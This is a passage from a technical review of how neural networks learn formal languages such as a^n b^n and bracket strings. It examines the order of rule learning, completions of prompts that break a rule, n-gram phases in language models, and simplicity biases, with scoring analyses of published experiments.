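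In these studies, short-range patterns can be detected in smaller samples than long-range ones, which is a good reason for networks to learn them first. But the stages appear as the training set grows, and each point on Cagnetta and Wyart's loss curve comes from networks trained on a different amount of data. The a^n b^n Transformer had all its data from the start, with no sampling noise to hide the long-range pattern, so sample size can't explain why it learned the order rule first.

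### Why the results differ

Schulz and colleagues found parallel learning, while Cagnetta and Wyart found learning in stages. Schulz and colleagues mention two reasons for the difference. First, Cagnetta and Wyart used grammars that have no recursion and generate only finitely many strings. Second, their networks predict only the last symbol. Schulz and colleagues leave a theory that covers both results to future work.

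Last-symbol prediction seems to matter more than the finite language in producing stages. A network that predicts every symbol gets feedback on every part of the grammar from the first update. If it predicts only the last symbol, it has one prediction to improve, and distant parts of the string matter only when they help predict that symbol. It is harder to see why a finite language would cause stages by itself.

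The two studies differ in at least two other ways. One plots the loss against training time and the other against training set size, so both results could hold for the same network. The parts of the first two grammars in Schulz and colleagues are also side by side or in separate strings, whereas each level of the Cagnetta and Wyart trees depends on the one below. The grammar's structure seems to matter too, since Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta saw plateaus in dense grammars but not in sparse ones.

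The a^n b^n experiment has a finite training language, like one of the studies, but its network predicts every symbol, like the other. We therefore can't predict its result from the two reasons that Schulz and colleagues give. One could settle the matter by training networks on the fixed-tree grammars to predict either every symbol or only the last one, and plotting both losses against training time.

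### Smaller languages and looser rules

The order rule doesn't define a subgrammar of a^n b^n. A subgrammar is made by dropping rules from a grammar, which leaves fewer strings. For example, dropping the rule that replaces S with aSb leaves only ab. The order rule on its own allows more strings than a^n b^n does. So even if networks never learned simple subgrammars first, that wouldn't contradict the a^n b^n result.

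The language a^n b^n is an outer subgrammar of the looser language made up of one or more a's followed by one or more b's, not the reverse. A grammar with four rules, which replace S with aSb, aS, Sb or ab, generates every string in the looser language. Keeping only the first and last rules gives a^n b^n.

"Simple parts first" and "loose constraint first" therefore predict different mistakes. A network that learned simple parts first might handle ab and aabb but fail on longer strings. Its output would be nearly all correct but would leave out much of the language. A network that learned the loose constraint first would produce the correct strings of every length, along with many incorrect ones such as aaaaabbb. A network could also do both, by learning the order rule for all strings and then learning to count in short strings before long ones.

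Schulz and colleagues report that their networks learned the parts of each grammar in parallel, which is evidence against "simple parts first" in those grammars. They didn't test whether the networks learned a looser version of each grammar before the full one.

They also tested whether training networks on a simpler part of the grammar first helps. They trained some networks on a subgrammar for ten epochs before switching to the full grammar, and trained others on the full grammar throughout, using 30 seeds for each. Starting with the subgrammar lowered the final loss of two-layer Transformers, even though it left less time for the full grammar. Four-layer Transformers showed no such advantage.

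In a similar experiment, researchers could train some networks on strings that only have to obey the looser order rule, then switch them to a^n b^n. If networks normally learn the full language by narrowing down from the order rule, the earlier training should shorten the second stage. If it made no difference or slowed learning, that would suggest that networks learn order alongside counting rather than as a foundation for it.

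### Word statistics in natural text

Natural text has no short list of rules, so researchers compare language models with simpler predictors. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, so a unigram model uses only each word's frequency, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four words.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, made this comparison for 1,418 checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in training. Some came from Pythia, a family of openly available Transformers with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They also trained 18 models, with six seeds each for a Transformer, Mamba and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). For each seed, they trained all three architectures on the same text in the same order. They then measured the probability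 each checkpoint assigned to words in sentences that were not in any model's training data.

The models' predictions first came to resemble those of a unigram model, then a bigram model, and so on up to 5-grams. As they moved towards each longer n-gram, they moved away from the shorter ones, and the larger models moved further. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 new models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher at every step, across seeds and architectures. This agreement is far better evidence of a consistent order than one training run per architecture.

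Michaelov and colleagues also tried to predict the models' word probabilities from each word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning was to that of the preceding words. The fit was best early in training, when word frequency dominated and the three quantities together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation between words, depending on the model. The fit then dropped sharply, though it never fell below 50%. The largest Pythia models departed furthest from these predictions late in training, when they were also starting to outperform smaller models on standard tests.

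In 2024, Chang, Tu and Bergen had already found the progression up to 5-grams in five small GPT-2 models, and Belrose and colleagues had shown that Pythia's predictions moved towards those of unigram and bigram models and then away again. Michaelov and colleagues extended the finding to other architectures and much larger models.

The timing of the phases is also evidence against the view that networks move from simple to complex explanations just because they have trained on more examples, as they would if training time acted like sample size. The Pythia models processed about two million tokens per update, compared with about half a million for the other models. If the phases began after a certain amount of text, Pythia should have reached them in about a quarter as many updates, but it generally took more. The two groups had different training data, which weakens the comparison.

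The progression through n-grams looks like the narrowing that Mészáros and colleagues describe. A bigram model allows any string whose neighbouring pairs all appear in the training data. A trigram model also requires every triple to appear, so it allows fewer strings, and longer n-grams tighten the constraint further.

But n-gram models can follow the counting rule only on very short strings. A 5-gram model predicts each symbol from the previous four, so after bbbb it makes the same prediction whether the string began with five a's or a hundred. Of the 128 training strings in a^n b^n, ab is the only one whose end it could predict with certainty. The results from natural text therefore support the claim that networks learn local patterns early, but they are much weaker evidence about how a network later learns a rule that depends on the whole string.

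They also can't separate simplicity from frequency, because word frequencies and common word pairs are simple to learn and affect the loss at nearly every position.

### Do the early patterns stay in the network?

Nobody has checked whether the a^n b^n Transformer keeps what it learned about order and builds counting on top of it, but Chang and Bergen (2025) ran a similar test on models of natural text in *Bigram Subnetworks*.

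They searched trained models for a small subset of weights that could make bigram predictions when all other weights, except those in the embeddings and normalisation layers, were set to zero. They found such subsets in Transformers with up to a billion parameters. About ten million weights were enough to match a bigram model closely, regardless of the full model's size. In the largest Pythia model they studied, they found a subset with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings whose losses had a correlation of 0.959 with the bigram model's losses.

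Chang and Bergen then removed only these weights from the fully trained models. The loss rose sharply, and the models produced incoherent text that repeated one common token. Removing a random subset of the same size had almost no effect. Before the removal, these models no longer behaved like bigram models, but they still depended on the weights that could make bigram predictions.

Chang and Bergen also looked for these subsets at different points in training. The subsets matched the bigram model best after about 4,000 updates, more than 2,000 updates after the full model's predictions were closest to it. After that, matching the bigram model took more weights. With 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation fell from 0.949 at update 4,000 to 0.919 at update 143,000. They suggest that the model may have partly reused these weights for more subtle predictions.

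This is the best available evidence that networks build on the simple patterns they learn early. However, the search procedure can find subsets that partly imitate a bigram model even in a network with random weights, especially if that network is given the trained network's token embeddings. Finding a subset therefore doesn't prove that the trained network used it. The removal experiment is more convincing, although it doesn't show that the same weights had the same function throughout training.

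Researchers could use the same search to run the intervention suggested earlier for a^n b^n. They would look in the trained Transformer for a subset of weights that follows the order rule but can't count, then remove it and see whether counting fails too. Repeating the search at several points in training would show whether the subset first appears during the order-only stage.

### In sequence, or in parallel at different speeds?

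*Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023), which compares language models with children, distinguishes sequential from parallel learning. In sequential learning, a network doesn't start on a harder skill until it has mastered an easier one. In parallel learning, it improves at both from the beginning but at different speeds. A network could master the skills in the same order either way.

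Evanson and colleagues trained 48 GPT-2 models with different seeds and tested them every 100 updates on 96 kinds of sentence pair. Each pair had a grammatical sentence and a similar ungrammatical one, and a model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The models ended up above chance on 64 of the 96 tests. To find out whether the models learned these skills one after another or in parallel, the researchers checked whether accuracy was already rising over the first three measurements and whether the skills improved at different rates.

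The models learned the skills in a fairly consistent order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between runs. But they learned them in parallel, since scores on 95% of the tests were already improving within the first 300 updates, including the tests that the models mastered last. On three skills that researchers had also studied in children, 46 of the 48 models followed the children's order.

Evanson and colleagues point out that this order could reflect either how common a structure is or how complex it is. They also found that the early rise in the models' average score on the hardest of the three structures came from a shortcut, not from learning the grammar. In a sentence such as "The cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a model can choose the right verb by matching it to "lady" instead of "cat". When the two nouns differed in number, the models failed on this structure.

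The a^n b^n curves have the same problem. The string aaaabbbb obeys both rules, so its probability rises when a network learns about order, even if the network hasn't started to count. If we applied the test to that string's curve, a network that couldn't count would seem to be learning both rules at the same time.

A better test would use pairs of strings like those that Evanson and colleagues used. To test order, researchers could compare aaaabbbb with bbbbaaaa. To test counting, they could compare aaaabbbb with both aaaaabbb and aaabbbbb, so that a preference for one letter would cancel out. A network that had learned only to repeat symbols would score at chance on both tests. A bigram model would always pass the order test but score at chance on the counting test, because it gives aaaabbbb, aaaaabbb and aaabbbbb the same probability. The same comparisons work for longer strings.

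Researchers could also sample strings from the network and count how many obey each rule. The exact percentages for some simple models are easy to work out, leaving aside empty strings:

| Model | Strings that obey the order rule | Strings with equal counts |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol frequencies | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Repetition | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Bigram | 100% | 0.8% |
| Full language | 100% | 100% |

A frequency model often produces equal numbers of a's and b's by chance in very short strings such as ab and ba. Once a network learns that symbols repeat, it produces longer strings, and these chance matches become rarer. If the a^n b^n Transformer went through these stages, the share of its strings with equal counts should have fallen before it rose. If it had been learning to count from the start, that share should have fallen less or not at all.

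The published curves don't show whether the models learned the two rules in sequence or in parallel at different speeds. The Transformer learned them in sequence if aaaabbbb's share of the probability on order-rule strings stayed near or below the bigram level of one seventh until those strings had nearly all the probability. The LSTM's brief order-only stage is consistent with either explanation. Mamba's run can't distinguish between them because the model initially favored order-rule strings.

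Checking only whether a skill improves early is also a weak test. In the earlier example of a linear network with one strong and one weak feature, both features grow from the first update, so learning counts as parallel by this test, even though a plot would show the network learning one feature after the other. It would be more informative to report a network's accuracy on the counting test when it first reaches 90% on the order test. A score near 50% would mean the network had barely begun to count, and 75% would mean it was already halfway from guessing to perfect accuracy.

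## Which rule do models keep when a prompt breaks the other?

A fully trained network obeys both rules of a^n b^n on ordinary prompts, so its output there can't show which rule it would follow if it could obey only one. Researchers can test this by giving the network a prompt that already breaks one rule and letting it finish the string. The prompt bbaab has a's after b's, which no continuation can repair, but adding one more a gives three of each letter. Mészáros and colleagues use the term "rule extrapolation" for completing such a prompt so that the whole string obeys the other rule.

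If a network keeps whichever rule it learned first, the Transformer should follow the order rule on these prompts and apply the counting rule less reliably. The published scores roughly fit this prediction, but how well they fit depends heavily on how the researchers calculated them.

### Why the loss can't decide

A model's excess loss over the lowest possible value is a sum over all the prefixes it might have to continue:

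excess loss = Σ_x p(x) × D(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that a string in the training language begins with x, and D(x) is the model's excess loss on the symbol after x. For an impossible prompt like abba, p(x) is zero, so two models can both reach the lowest possible loss and still continue the prompt differently, however much data they are trained on. Reizinger and colleagues call this functional non-identifiability.

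*Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation in a simple programmin language* describes the same problem in programming terms. A program for completing a^n b^n strings might have a contract that requires it to produce a valid string whenever the input can still become one. An input like abba can't, so the program could print anything or run forever without breaking the contract.

Training still affects these completions indirectly. A network uses the same weights after every prefix, so an update that improves its prediction after aaab also changes its prediction after abba. How that second prediction changes depends on the network's inductive bias, which the loss doesn't measure.

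### Three kinds of training, nearly the same loss

Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this with a five-layer Transformer trained on a^n b^n. They gave it every impossible prompt of length 8. The finished strings had equal numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds.

They also trained networks with an additional loss on impossible prompts. In the adversarial version, the target completion left the full sequence with one more of one letter than of the other. In the "oracle" version, it made the counts equal. This loss applied only to the completions, so the networks didn't learn to produce the impossible prompts.

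| Training | Validation loss | Strings with equal counts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The losses are close but not identical, so the experiment demonstrates the formula's exact result only approximately. It also shows that networks with such different behaviour exist, but not that ordinary training would ever produce the adversarial kind.

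In the later comparison of architectures, the LSTM, the xLSTM and Mamba all reached the same test loss on a^n b^n without any additional training, but their counting accuracy on impossible prompts ranged from 29.6% to 43.8%. The Transformer had a slightly worse loss but the highest accuracy, 65.7%.

### Six languages

Mészáros and colleagues ran the same kind of test on six languages. Each prompt broke one rule, and the table gives the percentage of completed strings that obeyed the other. "Linear" is a very simple model that couldn't learn these languages, and "chance" is a model that picks every symbol at random.

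| Language | Rule that can still hold | Transformer | xLSTM | LSTM | Mamba | Linear | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that start with b and have an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 44.5 | 67.9 | 86.2 | 59.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| b^n a^2m | Even number of a's | 6.7 | 100 | 100 | 95.9 | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| a^n b^n | Equal counts | 65.7 | 43.8 | 37.6 | 29.6 | 27.5 | 15.4 |
| Nested brackets | Square brackets match and nest | 98.0 | 68.9 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 0 | 12.7 |
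| a^n b^n c^n | Equal counts | 18.7 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Matched brackets that needn't nest | Square brackets match | 98.0 | 76.7 | 100 | 68.4 | 0 | 12.7 |

(The chance figure for a^n b^n c^n looks like a misprint. The definition in the paper gives 3.3%.)

The LSTM does best on the first two languages, which are regular, though it ties with the xLSTM on the second. The Transformer does worst. It also failed to keep the number of a's even on ordinary prompts, as expected from its trouble with parity, so its low scores here are weak evidence of how it responds when a prompt breaks a rule. On the first language its standard deviation was 46 percentage points, which suggests that some seeds scored close to 100% and others close to 0%.

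The results for b^n a^2m come from very few distinct prompts. Only eight strings of length 8 can begin a string in that language, and the researchers made the impossible prompts by putting an a in front of these. The published order scores for these prompts are also puzzling. The LSTM, the xLSTM and the Transformer all score 0%, as if they had completely lost the order rule. But the linear model, which always stops at once, also scores 0%, although it scores 100% on a^n b^n for doing the same thing. The scoring seems to have treated an empty completion as a failure in one language and a success in the other. An LSTM can make the number of a's even by adding at most one a, which wouldn't break the order rule. I would therefore not count these zeros as evidence that the models lost the order rule.

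The bracket scores are high partly because those prompts are easy to finish. Each begins with a stray closing bracket and an opening square bracket, followed by a correctly matched sequence. Adding one closing square bracket completes the string without any further violation. In a^n b^n, however, some prompts force the model to choose between the rules.

### How the researchers scored the completions

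Four decisions affect the a^n b^n figures.

Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy for each rule instead of the final one because, they say, small differences in loss can go with large differences in behaviour on impossible prompts. That is true, but it is also a reason to expect a network's highest score to overstate its accuracy. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), Transformers were trained on additions of up to length 16 and related tasks of up to length 32. Their accuracy on the trained lengths of addition rose quickly and stayed stable, but their accuracy on additions of length 17 to 32 swung widely during training and varied a lot between seeds, even with the same data. If accuracy varied around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 100 independent readings would typically be about 75%. Successive readings from one network are similar, so the real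 inflation would be smaller.

This selection may help explain why the two papers report such different averages for the Transformer, 43.7% and 65.7%. Reizinger and colleagues mention no such selection when they describe their metrics. The later network also had seven layers instead of five, which may account for some of the difference.

Both papers used greedy decoding, in which the network always adds the symbol it considers most likely. A network can therefore score perfectly even if it only weakly prefers the correct symbols. Suppose a completion requires three correct choices and the network gives each a probability of 60%. Greedy decoding always gets the completion right, while sampling from the network's probabilities gets it right only 22% of the time. When Mészáros and colleagues switched to sampling, the LSTM, rather than the Transformer, appeared to do best overall, though they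 left the xLSTM and one bracket language out of that comparison. With greedy decoding, the Transformer kept its lead on the non-regular languages when they tried other learning rates and another optimiser, and compared each architecture at its best settings.

They judged the order rule only on the part that the network added, since the prompt had usually broken the rule already. If the network completes abbb as abbbaa, the completion aa counts as correct even though it puts an a directly after a b. The completion abaa would count as wrong because it has an a after a b of its own. All the architectures scored 100%, but so did the linear model, because an empty completion can't contain a mistake. The score shows that no completion went back from b to a, but the networks may still have written an a after the b's in the prompt.

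Finally, Reizinger and colleagues counted only completions that ended within the limit of 300 symbols, explaining that unfinished strings would otherwise lower the score unfairly. That makes sense for aaa, which a network might be turning into a very long valid string. For impossible prompts, the drawback is that a completion that never ends isn't counted as wrong.

### What the 251 prompts require

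The test uses all 256 strings of eight a's and b's except the five that can still become a^n b^n, which leaves 251. Neither paper breaks them down by what it would take to make the counts equal, but this is easy to work out:

- 69 prompts, such as abababab, already have four of each letter, so the network only has to stop.
- 89 prompts, such as baaaaaaa, have too many a's, so the network only has to add b's.
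- 93 prompts, such as abbbabbb, have too many b's, so the network has to add at least one a after a b.

Four of the 93 prompts, from aaabbbbb to bbbbbbbb, follow the order rule, but the network would have to break it to make the counts equal.

The linear model gets the 69 balanced prompts right by stopping every time. Those prompts are 27.5% of the 251 tested, which matches the model's published score. A model can therefore score well above chance (15.4%) without counting. Chance is lower because a model that picks symbols at random often unbalances a prompt that was already balanced. The adversarially trained networks scored 0%, so they never stopped right after a balanced prompt.

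Different strategies lead to these scores:

| What the network does | Balanced (69) | Needs b's (89) | Needs a's (93) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 27.5% |
| Uses only the a's before the first b to decide when to stop | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 27.5% |
| Adds b's until the counts match, otherwise stops | Right | Right | Wrong | 62.9% |
| Balances the counts unless that means writing an a directly after a b | Right | Right | 29 right | 74.5% |
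| Balances the counts with either letter | Right | Right | Right | 100% |
| Adds b's until the counts match, but never stops if there are already too many | Right | Right | Not counted | 100% |

The second strategy would work perfectly on ordinary prompts. After aaaaab, a network could count the five opening a's and stop at ten symbols, without comparing the total numbers of a's and b's. If the string is already too long, it stops at once. On impossible prompts this network scores no better than one that always stops, because it ignores any a's that come after the first b. A network with a low score may therefore still have learned when strings in a^n b^n should end, but by a method that works only when the letters are in order.

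The third strategy is the best possible for a network that strictly keeps the order rule. All 251 prompts contain a b, so such a network can never add an a. It can balance at most 158 prompts (62.9%).

### What does 66% mean?

The Transformer's 65.7% is only about three points above what a network could score without writing a single a, so it is weak evidence that the Transformer separated the two rules and often kept applying the counting rule after the order rule had failed. If it used something like the third strategy, it still generalised, because it must have compared the total counts in unfamiliar, jumbled strings such as baaaaaaa. But it wouldn't have followed the counting rule where doing so conflicts with the order rule, which is the more impressive behaviour that "rule extrapolation" suggests.

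The earlier experiment fits this strategy surprisingly well. The best score that Reizinger and colleagues report for ordinary training is 62.9%, which is 158 out of 251 to the last digit they give. The worst score after oracle training, which explicitly taught networks to add a's where needed, is just above it at 63.4%. Perhaps the best ordinary network used exactly the third strategy, although other combinations of right and wrong answers could produce the same total. (The range for ordinary training is slightly too wide for 20 scores with the standard deviation they report, 4.7 points, so it may include other runs or several points in training.)

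The same comparison works for a^n b^n c^n, where the prompts have five letters. Of the 243 possible strings, 239 can't begin a string in the language. A network that never adds a letter out of order can balance 42 of these. Of those 42, 29 need only one more c, such as abcab, and the other 13 need some b's and then some c's, such as abaaa. Such a network could therefore score at most 17.6%, and the Transformer's average was 18.7%. In both languages, the Transformer's average is close to the highest score possible without adding letters out of order.

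But the third strategy can't describe every run of the Transformers trained on a^n b^n. Their five scores averaged 65.7% with a standard deviation of 16.2 points, which is possible only if at least one was below 62.9% and at least one reached about 73%. A network that reached 73% may have written a's after b's, perhaps only where the prompt already ended in a. Of the 93 prompts, 29 end in a, which is enough to raise the maximum score to 74.5%.

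The rule about unfinished strings makes even that uncertain. A network might stop only when the numbers of a's and b's are equal. If a prompt already had more b's than a's, the network would keep writing b's until it reached the limit. The researchers would then leave out that prompt and score the network only on the ones it could balance. In the extreme case, it would score 100% without ever writing an a.

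The other architectures' averages were closer to that of a model that always stops. Assuming all their completions ended, Mamba balanced about 74 prompts on average, only five more than such a model, while the LSTM balanced about 94 and the xLSTM about 110. In Neptune's *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization [Paper Reflection]* (2025), a summary of this work on a software company's blog, the researchers write that most models still obey the counting rule on such prompts. On a^n b^n, only the Transformer did so more than half the time, and more than half of the balanced completions it needed for that score came from prompts where it could stop or add b's.

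Only the completions can settle this. The researchers would need to report accuracy separately for the groups of 69, 89 and 93 prompts, and how many completions in each group never ended. If the Transformer balanced many of the 93 by adding a's, the stronger reading of rule extrapolation would be right. If it balanced none, the 66% would come from a network that counts only as far as the order rule allows.

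### The human pilot

Mészáros and colleagues also gave a version of the task to 14 people through an online questionnaire. For a^n b^n, participants saw three examples, aabb, aaabbb and aaaaaabbbbbb, and then completed strings such as baa and bba as they saw fit. They could leave the answer blank if they thought a string was already complete. After the researchers removed invalid answers, 41.5% of the completions produced equal counts of a and b, and 62.3% kept the order rule, judged on the added part.

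The Transformer beat both figures, but the comparison means very little. The participants saw three strings, while the network had seen all 128, and their prompts had three or four letters instead of eight. Prompt choice alone also changes the score a lot. The paper mentions five prompts for this language but lists only four, and adding b's or stopping would get three of those four right, or 75%. Nobody told the participants that there were two rules, and from three examples they could reasonably decide that the strings were symmetrical blocks, or that baa should be followed by another baa.

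The researchers call the pilot non-representative and draw no statistical conclusions from it. The one contrast I find interesting is that people often went back from b to a within their own completions, which the networks apparently never did. Perhaps the people were copying the prompt's pattern.

### Does the order of learning predict the completions?

The results on a^n b^n are consistent with the network learning the order rule first and keeping it, then learning the counting rule but applying it only partly outside the training data. If the Transformer always followed the order rule when the two conflicted, its counting score could not exceed 62.9%, and most of the evidence puts the score close to that limit.

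But the order of learning may not explain which rule models keep. A network needs only one symbol to apply the order rule, and that symbol looks the same in an impossible prompt as in an ordinary one. The counting rule depends on the whole string, which is unfamiliar in an impossible prompt. Being local could make a rule both quick to learn and hard to disrupt, without either property causing the other.

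The order of learning doesn't explain the differences between architectures either. In the plotted runs, order-rule strings increased before aaaabbbb became dominant in both the Transformer and the LSTM, yet their counting scores on impossible prompts were 65.7% and 37.6%, respectively. The Transformer's order-only stage was longer, so if a long stage made the order rule harder to override, we might have expected the Transformer to score lower. This argument is weak in either direction because there is only one plotted run for each architecture and the two differ in many other ways.

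A rule learned early may not survive training. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes a way to track this in small Transformers trained on text. One of its rules is that "she" should follow a recent feminine cue. Throughout training, the researchers test the rule on prompts where it conflicts with another pattern, and sort each result into one of five outcomes. One outcome, "displaced", means the model can still handle the construction without a conflict, but no longer follows the rule when there is one. The same design would work for a^n b^n, with the 93 prompts as the conflict cases and ordinary prompts as the control. It would show whether a network that has just learned to count ever writes a's after b's, and whether it later stops.

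As of October 2026, no published study appears to have recorded both when each network learned each a^n b^n rule and how the same network then completed impossible prompts. Such a study would need about 30 runs with different seeds to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderately strong correlation of 0.5 between the length of the order-only stage and the score on the 93 prompts. Researchers should also plot the runs individually. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, networks trained on a bracket task split into a group with almost no correct answers on new kinds of input and a group with high accuracy. If the a^n b^n Transformers split in the same way, their average of 66% might not be close to any single network's score.

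Even if there were a correlation, a third factor, such as the initial weights, could cause both. Researchers could test this more directly by changing the order of learning, for example by giving the end symbol more weight in the loss. If some of those networks learned to count before they learned the order rule, and then wrote a's on the 93 prompts far more often than ordinary networks do, that would be good evidence that the order of learning affects how a network completes an impossible prompt. If their completions were the same as those of ordinary networks, the local nature of the order rule would be the better explanation.

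## When either rule fits the data, does the simpler one win?

If a network has learned only the order rule of a^n b^n, training keeps pushing it towards the counting rule. In some training sets, though, two rules both give the right answer on every example. A network that finds either one then has little more to gain from training, so a preference for simple rules could decide which one it ends up with. Researchers can test finished networks on examples where the rules disagree, instead of having to catch a brief stage in the middle of training.

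### Equal counts or proper nesting?

The main experiment of this kind in this report comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, which trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets. One possible rule is to accept a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. A stricter rule also requires the brackets to nest properly, which means that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The string (()) obeys both rules, ((() breaks both, and ))(( obeys only the first.

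Half of the training strings obeyed both rules and half obeyed neither, so either rule was enough for a perfect score. The researchers then tested each network on 1,000 strings like ))((. A network that only compares the counts should accept all of them, and one that checks nesting should reject all of them.

The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads in each. The researchers also tried three strengths of weight decay (the shrinking of weights described earlier for AdamW), one of which was zero. They ran each setting with 15 combinations of initial weights and data order. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds it had seen in training.

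| Layers | Networks | Accepted every badly nested string | Rejected at least 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

The one-layer networks fit well with the researchers' conclusion that networks follow one rule or another, with little in between, but many of the deeper ones followed neither rule consistently. Only three of the 270 networks rejected every badly nested string, and only 53% settled into rejecting either at most 20% or at least 80% of these strings.

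### The simplest rule depends on the network

None of the one-layer networks learned nesting, but this is weak evidence of a bias toward the simpler rule, because a one-layer network probably can't learn nesting at all. To check nesting, a network has to compute at each position whether closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, and then check whether this happened anywhere in the string. One layer of attention can do the first step, but it takes another layer to collect the results from all positions. Many of the deeper networks had attention heads that tracked nesting violations, but these heads were never in the first layer.

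The deeper networks could learn either rule, and they often did not learn the equal-count rule. Only 2% of the two-layer networks accepted more than 80% of the badly nested strings. Among the three-layer networks, 20 of 90 accepted more than 90% of these strings.

Weight decay gives a further test because it favours solutions that need only small weights. If comparing counts were the simplest solution for every network, weight decay should have favoured it at every depth. It did in one- and three-layer networks, but in two-layer networks it favoured nesting, which all of them learned under the strongest weight decay. The researchers take this as evidence that the simplest rule depends on the network's settings.

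The formal measures of simplicity rank the two rules differently here too. The equal-count rule has the shorter program because nesting adds a condition. But the equal-count rule accepts 184,756 strings of length 20, compared with 16,796 for nesting, and its average sensitivity is 11 times as high, so nesting is simpler by average sensitivity.

Chance also had a large effect. Changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data could shift a network's rejection rate for badly nested strings by more than 90 percentage points. The three-layer networks had about 153,000 weights, roughly as many as the a^n b^n Transformer, for which we have one published learning curve. Architecture mattered too. All the LSTMs rejected more than 60% of the badly nested strings, so none had learned the equal-count rule.

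Networks could settle on the equal-count rule at about the time they mastered the training task. Those that settled on nesting often did so much later, after their accuracy on familiar strings had stopped improving. A network can therefore end up with the rule that takes longer to learn.

### A shortcut that survives training

Eighteen of the one-layer networks instead rejected about 55% of the badly nested strings, namely those that began with a closing bracket. All 18 came from the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay.

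The first symbol is a useful clue in this task because every properly nested string begins with an opening bracket, but only about half of the strings with unequal counts do. A network that used only the first symbol would classify 75% of the training strings correctly and could remove 31% of the initial loss, so it would be natural for a network to learn this clue early.

The researchers suggest that these networks learned the shortcut early and later suppressed it on familiar strings, but that it still controlled their answers on unfamiliar ones. Two observations support this. The shortcut disappeared when the researchers used weight decay, which tends to remove parts of a network that it no longer needs. Many one-layer networks that ended with the equal-count rule also went through periods in which they rejected about 55% of the test strings. However, the published curves show these periods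 only after the networks had reached 99% accuracy on familiar strings, and don't show whether the networks relied on the first symbol before that. If they did, their accuracy on familiar strings should have paused near 75%, with nearly all the errors on strings that had unequal counts and began with an opening bracket.

These 18 networks also have a simpler description, which the researchers don't discuss. A network might accept a string only if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening bracket. This rule gives the right answer on every training string. The counts are always equal in the test strings, so only the first symbol would affect the answer there. The network would then be applying one rule to every string and wouldn't need to suppress anything on familiar ones.

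On this account, the first-symbol check is an unnecessary condition that the network kept because it did no harm in training. Either way, 99% accuracy on familiar strings did not reveal that the first symbol still mattered.

In the same study, 96% of the two- and three-layer networks with a head that tracked nesting violations on familiar strings rejected most of the badly nested strings, so these heads helped to predict which rule a network followed. But when the researchers made all the attention uniform, so that the heads could no longer track violations, some of these networks rejected more badly nested strings than before. Finding a similar head in an a^n b^n network would therefore not be enough to show that the head enforces the rule.

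Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6 percentage points, but it often had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Researchers who disable part of an a^n b^n network should therefore check how it completes impossible prompts as well as ordinary ones.

### Which verb moves to the front?

Linguists have long used English questions to study a similar choice. To turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into a question, we move "does" to the front. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, while a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary that belongs to the main clause. Both rules give the right question here, but they give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The linear rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

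In 2020, McCoy, Frank and Linzen used this task to study where a preference for hierarchical rules might come from, and also found such a preference in recurrent networks. In 2023, Murty and colleagues reported that ordinary Transformers can learn hierarchical rules long after they have fitted the training data, and that networks of intermediate depth are most likely to do so. The bracket networks showed both patterns.

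Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis argued in 2025 that the training data drive this kind of hierarchical generalisation, and that it can be unstable. One plausible reason the data could influence the choice, even when both rules fit every example, is that a network has to predict more than which auxiliary moves. If the other predictions require it to keep track of clauses, it already has most of what it needs to apply the hierarchical rule.

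The 79 question-forming Transformers mentioned earlier followed the training procedure of Qin and colleagues. Each had six layers and about 19 million weights, and they differed essentially only in their seeds. The researchers' figures imply that 53 of the 79 networks, about two thirds, gave the main-clause auxiliary more than half of the probability, contrary to the linear rule, even though that rule is easier to state. Those figures describe how well the presence of a certain attention head predicted the rule a network followed.

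### When noise favours a simpler function

People may reasonably disagree about which rule is simpler in the bracket and question experiments. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured simplicity by average sensitivity and set a simple function against a more complex one.

They generated random bit strings, labeled each with a fixed function, and then flipped each input bit with some probability without changing the label. They trained networks on these noisy strings and tested them on clean ones to see whether the networks had recovered the original function.

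Noise can make the wrong function the best choice during training. Suppose a label is positive only if four particular bits are all 1. If noise flips 30% of the bits, a string in which all four are 1 after the noise had all four at 1 before it only 24% of the time. The best prediction is then always negative, so a network can minimise its loss without learning the function.

Parity and majority (with an odd number of relevant bits) don't have this problem, because the original function is also the best predictor on noisy strings. Transformers handled the noise well in these cases. On several majority tasks with modest noise, the median of 300 Transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs.

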